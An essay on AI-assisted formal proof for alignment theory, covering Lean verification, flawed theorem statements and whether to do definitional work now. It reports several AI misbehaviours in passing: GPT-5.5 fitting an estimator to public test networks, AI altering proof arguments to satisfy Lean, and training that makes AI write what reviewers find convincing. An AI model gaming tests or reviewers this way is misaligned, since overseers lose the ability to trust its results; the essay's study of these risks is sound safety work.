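Facts about networks are a borderline case. A network is a mathematical object, so its behaviour on a given set of inputs is provable in principle, and an AI that can write millions of lines of proof might prove some things that people never could. But the proof has to be short enough to write. If a network takes 100-bit inputs and has no structure that a proof can use, the only way to prove a statement about all of its inputs may be to try all $10^{30}$ of them. A better prover is more likely to find a short proof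 where one exists, but many true statements about a network may not have one.

### What AI has contributed so far

At least two results in alignment theory from 2026 came from AI. GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound, and an internal OpenAI model refuted one of ARC's conjectures about mechanistic estimators. In both cases, people had already framed the question, and the AI did not supply a missing definition.

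The AI safety startup Resolution is using AI on a larger piece of theory. Singular learning theory studies how the shape of a network's loss landscape (how its training error varies with its weights) affects how it generalises. The theory relies on Heisuke Hironaka's theorem about smoothing out the points where a geometric shape crosses itself or comes to a sharp tip. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how Resolution had AI translate a proof of this theorem into Lean. A researcher and several agents first wrote a 112-page plan that closely followed the existing literature. Another agent then directed the work, which took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced 600,000 lines. Resolution has since used the result to extend parts of singular learning theory, and hopes this will eventually help it shape how models learn. That would be valuable, but much more work would be needed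 to establish a premise about a particular model.

ARC's researchers also use AI extensively, and the organisation has advertised for someone to lead the automation of its technical work. In its estimation contest, nearly everyone who described their methods towards the end of Phase 1 said that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One entrant produced an 82-page report without ever opening a code editor. Another was suspicious of a sudden improvement and asked a second model to investigate, which found that GPT-5.5 had fitted the estimator to the public test networks. This was fairly easy to catch because the task had a numerical score and the organisers also graded entries on hidden networks.

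AI has probably made the most practical difference in software verification. The main example in de Moura (2026), *Lean*, a talk by Lean's chief architect, is zlib, a compression library written in C. A general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving translated zlib into Lean, got the translation to pass the test suite and proved it correct for every possible input. This matters for Guaranteed Safe AI, whose verifiers need proofs that used to take experts years. The geometry in Resolution cost about 23 cents per line. At seL4's ratio of proof to code, a 16,000-line program would need 310,000 lines of proof, which would cost about $70,000 at that price. This is only a rough guide, because lines of geometry and lines of program verification are not really comparable, but the cost of writing proofs no longer looks like the main obstacle.

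### Checking what a theorem says

A Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. It does not show that the statement means what its readers think, as Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Xena gives the example of a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \ge 3$$

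This statement looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof, so somebody would eventually notice the mistake.

A mistake is worse if it makes a statement too easy to prove. Suppose we want to prove that an agent obeys every valid shutdown command, but an error in the definition of "valid" means that no command can count as valid. The theorem is then true of every agent, including one that never shuts down, and Lean will accept the proof.

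The Riemann proof was checked so thoroughly that nobody had to read its 17 million lines to know that the theorem was true. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Lean's standard mathematical library, Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly the Mathlib statement, and several independent programs checked the proof itself. Two of these programs have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depended on only three standard axioms.

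This works less well when the definitions are new. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. *Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that reduces this work by ignoring material used only in a theorem's proof, but people still have to read the definitions that can affect what the theorem means.

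Alignment theorems would have the same problem, since researchers still disagree about how to define harm or corrigibility. The definitions in these theorems may be much shorter than Axiom's, but reviewers would also have to decide whether they describe the system the developer plans to deploy.

The paper may not match the code either. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the code proves one of its corollaries. OpenAI had not said that the code covered every main theorem, but readers could easily assume so if they saw only that a paper came with Lean code.

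Even when the code does prove the main theorem, it may use a different argument from the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI can change the argument while trying to produce code that Lean accepts, so the code may not support the written proof.

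A safety case might need only the formal theorem, but reviewers would also want to know which assumptions matter most and what happens if one is slightly false. They would normally learn this from the written argument. In December 2026, *Resolutions* (Bhatt and Kollár, 2026) published 4.5 million lines of Lean from an anonymous sender, with a proof that extends Hironaka's theorem to other number systems. An AI had read the code and written explanations of some of the results, but Bhatt and Kollár do not guarantee that the explanations match the code. If a safety theorem arrived like this, developers might know it was true long before anyone understood when it applied.

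### Why definitions are harder to check than proofs

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is a crisp task. Fuzzy tasks include deciding what an experiment implies about alignment, and human judgement about such questions is often systematically wrong. Choosing a definition of deception or corrigibility also seems to be a fuzzy task.

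Having more AI researchers helps much more with proofs, which Lean can check, than with definitions, which people have to judge. Suppose AI systems write 1,000 attempted proofs and 10 are correct. Lean accepts those 10 and rejects the rest. Now suppose they propose 1,000 definitions, 10 of them good, and human reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The reviewers accept 9 good definitions and about 50 bad ones, so roughly 85% of the definitions they accept are bad. Generating more candidates doesn't lower that percentage. If training has also taught the systems to write what reviewers find convincing, the reviewers will accept more than 5% of the bad ones.

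Bowkis and colleagues argue that this kind of training concentrates errors where people are least likely to catch them, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of their examples, a research agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And because the agents share weights and training data, a hundred of them may agree only because they all made the same mistake.

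In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that a medium carried light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon the idea. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

Theory has an advantage over the experimental work that Bowkis and colleagues mostly discuss, because a bad definition often has unacceptable consequences that somebody can derive, as Harms's did, and a proof assistant can check the derivation. Developers could therefore reward one AI system for proposing definitions and another for proving that those definitions have such consequences. People would still have to recognise that a consequence is unacceptable, which is usually easier than judging the definition itself but might not be easy if the consequence were a subtle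 form of manipulation.

### Preparing now or leaving it to later systems

Christiano thinks there is a 20–30% chance that current methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. Developers would then need a new approach, and he expects they could delay more powerful systems by months or years, not decades. That period would be chaotic. People would be busy with immediate threats, and AI systems might still produce conceptual research that was optimised to look good in the short term. Even if the research was good, people might not understand it quickly enough to trust it. Christiano therefore wants researchers to do as much of the thinking as they can beforehand.

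The case for waiting to work on alignment theory is that later AI systems will do the same work faster and better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, out of other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from did not improve the agents' results. If human guidance already adds so little, a theorist's next two years of work might save a future AI system only a few hours.

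Snider (2026) adds in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that AI became superhuman at research before it could act with broad autonomy in the real world. That order is lucky because it gives people time to use AI for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous. That time may be short. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project four months before the Riemann proof, and Christiano told Patel in November that the chance of superintelligence within a year was about one in three if developers did not slow down.

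Chen and colleagues provide good evidence for tasks with a benchmark, but they caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The search for definitions is that kind of research. They also note that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in deployment.

On balance, Christiano's argument is convincing for definitions and much less so for proofs. If a researcher spends 2027 trying to prove a precise conjecture by hand, a machine will probably prove it first. Turning a vague hope into a precise conjecture gives the machine something to prove, and gives everyone else time to look for mistakes in the statement before a safety case depends on it. Measurements of real networks should also start early, because some of them, such as observing a system's behaviour over six months, can't be sped up.
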